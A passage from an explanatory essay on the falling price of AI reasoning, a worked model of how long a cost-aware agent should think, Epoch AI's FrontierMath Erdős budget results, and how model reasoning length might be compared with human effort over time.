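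As models improved, their mistakes became more like people's and then less so. In experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, the smallest OpenAI models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, the largest GPT-3 models gave it more often than people did, and ChatGPT-4 never gave it. A model needs some ability to produce that answer and more to avoid it. If the resemblance in effort also rose and then fell, a study of two neighbouring models could find either trend, depending on the pair.

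### Two price trends

The price of computation matters because every version of the value-of-computation rule weighs thinking against its cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined archived token prices with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks to estimate how fast the price of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate used models that offered a better score or a lower price than their predecessors.

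| Benchmark | How many times cheaper each year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software repairs | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for software repairs is wide enough to include no fall in price. For the science questions, prices fell about 31-fold a year at the highest level of performance and 1.7-fold at the lowest.

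Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model scored best rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can be true. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper but the next 1% improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the best available performance costs 10 times as much. On the science questions, about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. But the rising trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

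The price of a token has changed much less than the price of an answer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, placed 782 models on a single scale of capability and measured how the list price per token changed at a fixed level of capability. This price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so the whole decline came from buyers getting more capable models for similar prices.

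This estimate depends heavily on the scale. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the annual fall shrank to around 30%, although the models stayed in almost the same order. The adjusted price also stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026. The data can't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, and Zhu has withdrawn an earlier result about that price.

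The research organisation Epoch AI reports a much faster decline, 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, this estimate tracks the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. A model that reaches the same answer with a tenth of the tokens therefore lowers that price tenfold, even if the price per token stays the same. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options, so they can't be used to test Epoch's estimate.

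### What a cheaper step does to the best policy

A small example shows how a resource-rational agent responds to these trends. Suppose the agent can't check its answer and must decide in advance how long to think. After *t* thousand tokens, it is right with probability 1 − e<sup>−t/τ</sup>. Here τ (tau) measures difficulty: the agent needs τ thousand tokens to reach a 63% chance and about three times as many to reach 95%. If a right answer is worth 1 and a thousand tokens cost κ, the agent should stop when a little more thinking adds exactly what it costs. That happens when e<sup>−t/τ</sup> / τ = κ, so the best length is

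t* = τ · ln(1 / (κτ)),

or zero if κτ is 1 or more. The agent's chance of being right is then 1 − κτ. The table gives the best number of tokens, and the resulting accuracy, for three problems.

| Price of 1,000 tokens (κ) | Easy (τ = 1) | Middling (τ = 10) | Hard (τ = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,000 (95%) | 6,900 (50%) | None (0%) |
| 0.005 | 5,300 (99.5%) | 30,000 (95%) | 69,300 (50%) |
| 0.0005 | 7,600 (99.95%) | 53,000 (99.5%) | 300,000 (95%) |

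Each tenfold fall in the price of thinking shifts the pattern of accuracy one problem to the right. The agent becomes nearly perfect on problems it already found worthwhile and starts working on one it used to skip. A lower price doesn't always reduce total spending on thinking. After the first price cut, the agent spends less on the easy and middling problems but starts spending on the hard one, so its total spending rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52.

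However, the most the agent spends on any one problem stays at about 0.35, so the formula alone can't explain why record performance gets several times more expensive each year. The hardest answers must also be worth more to whoever pays for them, as they might be to a developer who wants the best score.

If the agent instead becomes ten times quicker at every problem while tokens still cost 0.05 per thousand, its accuracy and total cost are the same as after a tenfold price cut, but it uses only a tenth as many tokens: about 500, 3,000 and 6,900. On the easy problem its trace gets shorter, whereas a price cut would make it longer. The list price of a token has hardly fallen, so recent progress looks more like a gain in skill. But training can also make long traces more useful. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible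 largely by letting models use longer outputs productively.

The benefit a person needs to justify a given amount of thinking doesn't fall tenfold in a year or two. Suppose a person's effort stays at the first row of the table while a model's moves from the first row to the last. Both follow the same formula throughout, but the amounts of thought they give each problem diverge. At first, both give the middling problem 2.3 times as much thought as the easy one and skip the hard one. By the end, the model gives the middling problem 7 times as much thought as the easy one, and the hard problem 39 times as much.

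A correlation might not reveal this change. The person and the model still both spend longer on the middling problem than on the easy one, but only the person abandons the hard one. In the six tasks that Hu and colleagues used, people's average accuracy ranged from 72% to 96%, so people could solve most of the problems. Studies with such problems could report a stable resemblance for years while models and people diverged widely on harder ones. The long failed attempts that Wang found on visual puzzles would fit this account, but a model that had no reason to stop could also produce them.

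### Budgets at the frontier

Some problems remain too expensive to solve however cheap tokens become. Epoch AI tested five models on 68 of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

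Only a then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. It solved two, in a run that cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then made many more attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets or a different setup, and the total rose to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution | Solved in the official run |
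|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

The limit clearly mattered, since every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300. But more than ten times the money produced only two and a half times as many solutions, and 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems all failed. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, put the expected cost of a solution in the official run at about $10,000. Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of a solution, which the model wasn't told. These results date from September, and by October 29, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many through a large release of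 proofs by OpenAI.

Astra's 66 failed attempts all used their full budget because the software kept each one going until the model had a proof or ran out of money. The model also gained nothing by leaving money unspent, so these attempts don't show that it persists where a person would give up.

A pricing error in the official run reveals more about how the model handles a budget. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. When Astra's actual spending reached $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. (The researchers later excluded a solution to problem 1 that had actually cost $405.) Adamczewski and Bloom write that the model paced its work by the figure it saw. If so, a current frontier model can adjust its work to a stated budget over many hours. They didn't run it with the correct figure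 for comparison, though, so nobody knows how much its behaviour would have changed or whether it would have improved.

### Following the likeness over time

Companies hide the full reasoning traces of many leading models, but researchers can still measure how long the reasoning is. Davidson, for example, compared the token counts of three closed models with people's response times. Without the full traces, however, researchers can't check whether the extra tokens contributed to the answer. Those three models are no longer at the frontier, and none of Davidson, Arthur, or de Varda and colleagues made a matched comparison using GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Each study also tested its set of models only once, so none tracked the resemblance across successive generations of one model family.

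A study that did so would need to give each new model the same problems, including some that most people abandon, average several traces per problem, and compare the results with the same human times. It should record how steeply trace length rises with human time as well as the correlation between them. Researchers would also need to know which models learned by distillation, because a change in training could be mistaken for an effect of capability. If models keep a human-like rule while each step of thinking takes fewer resources, the correlation should hold on problems people can solve, trace length should rise more steeply with human time, and the resemblance should break down first on problems people give up on. If copied traces are the main influence, the correlation should fall even on problems people solve.
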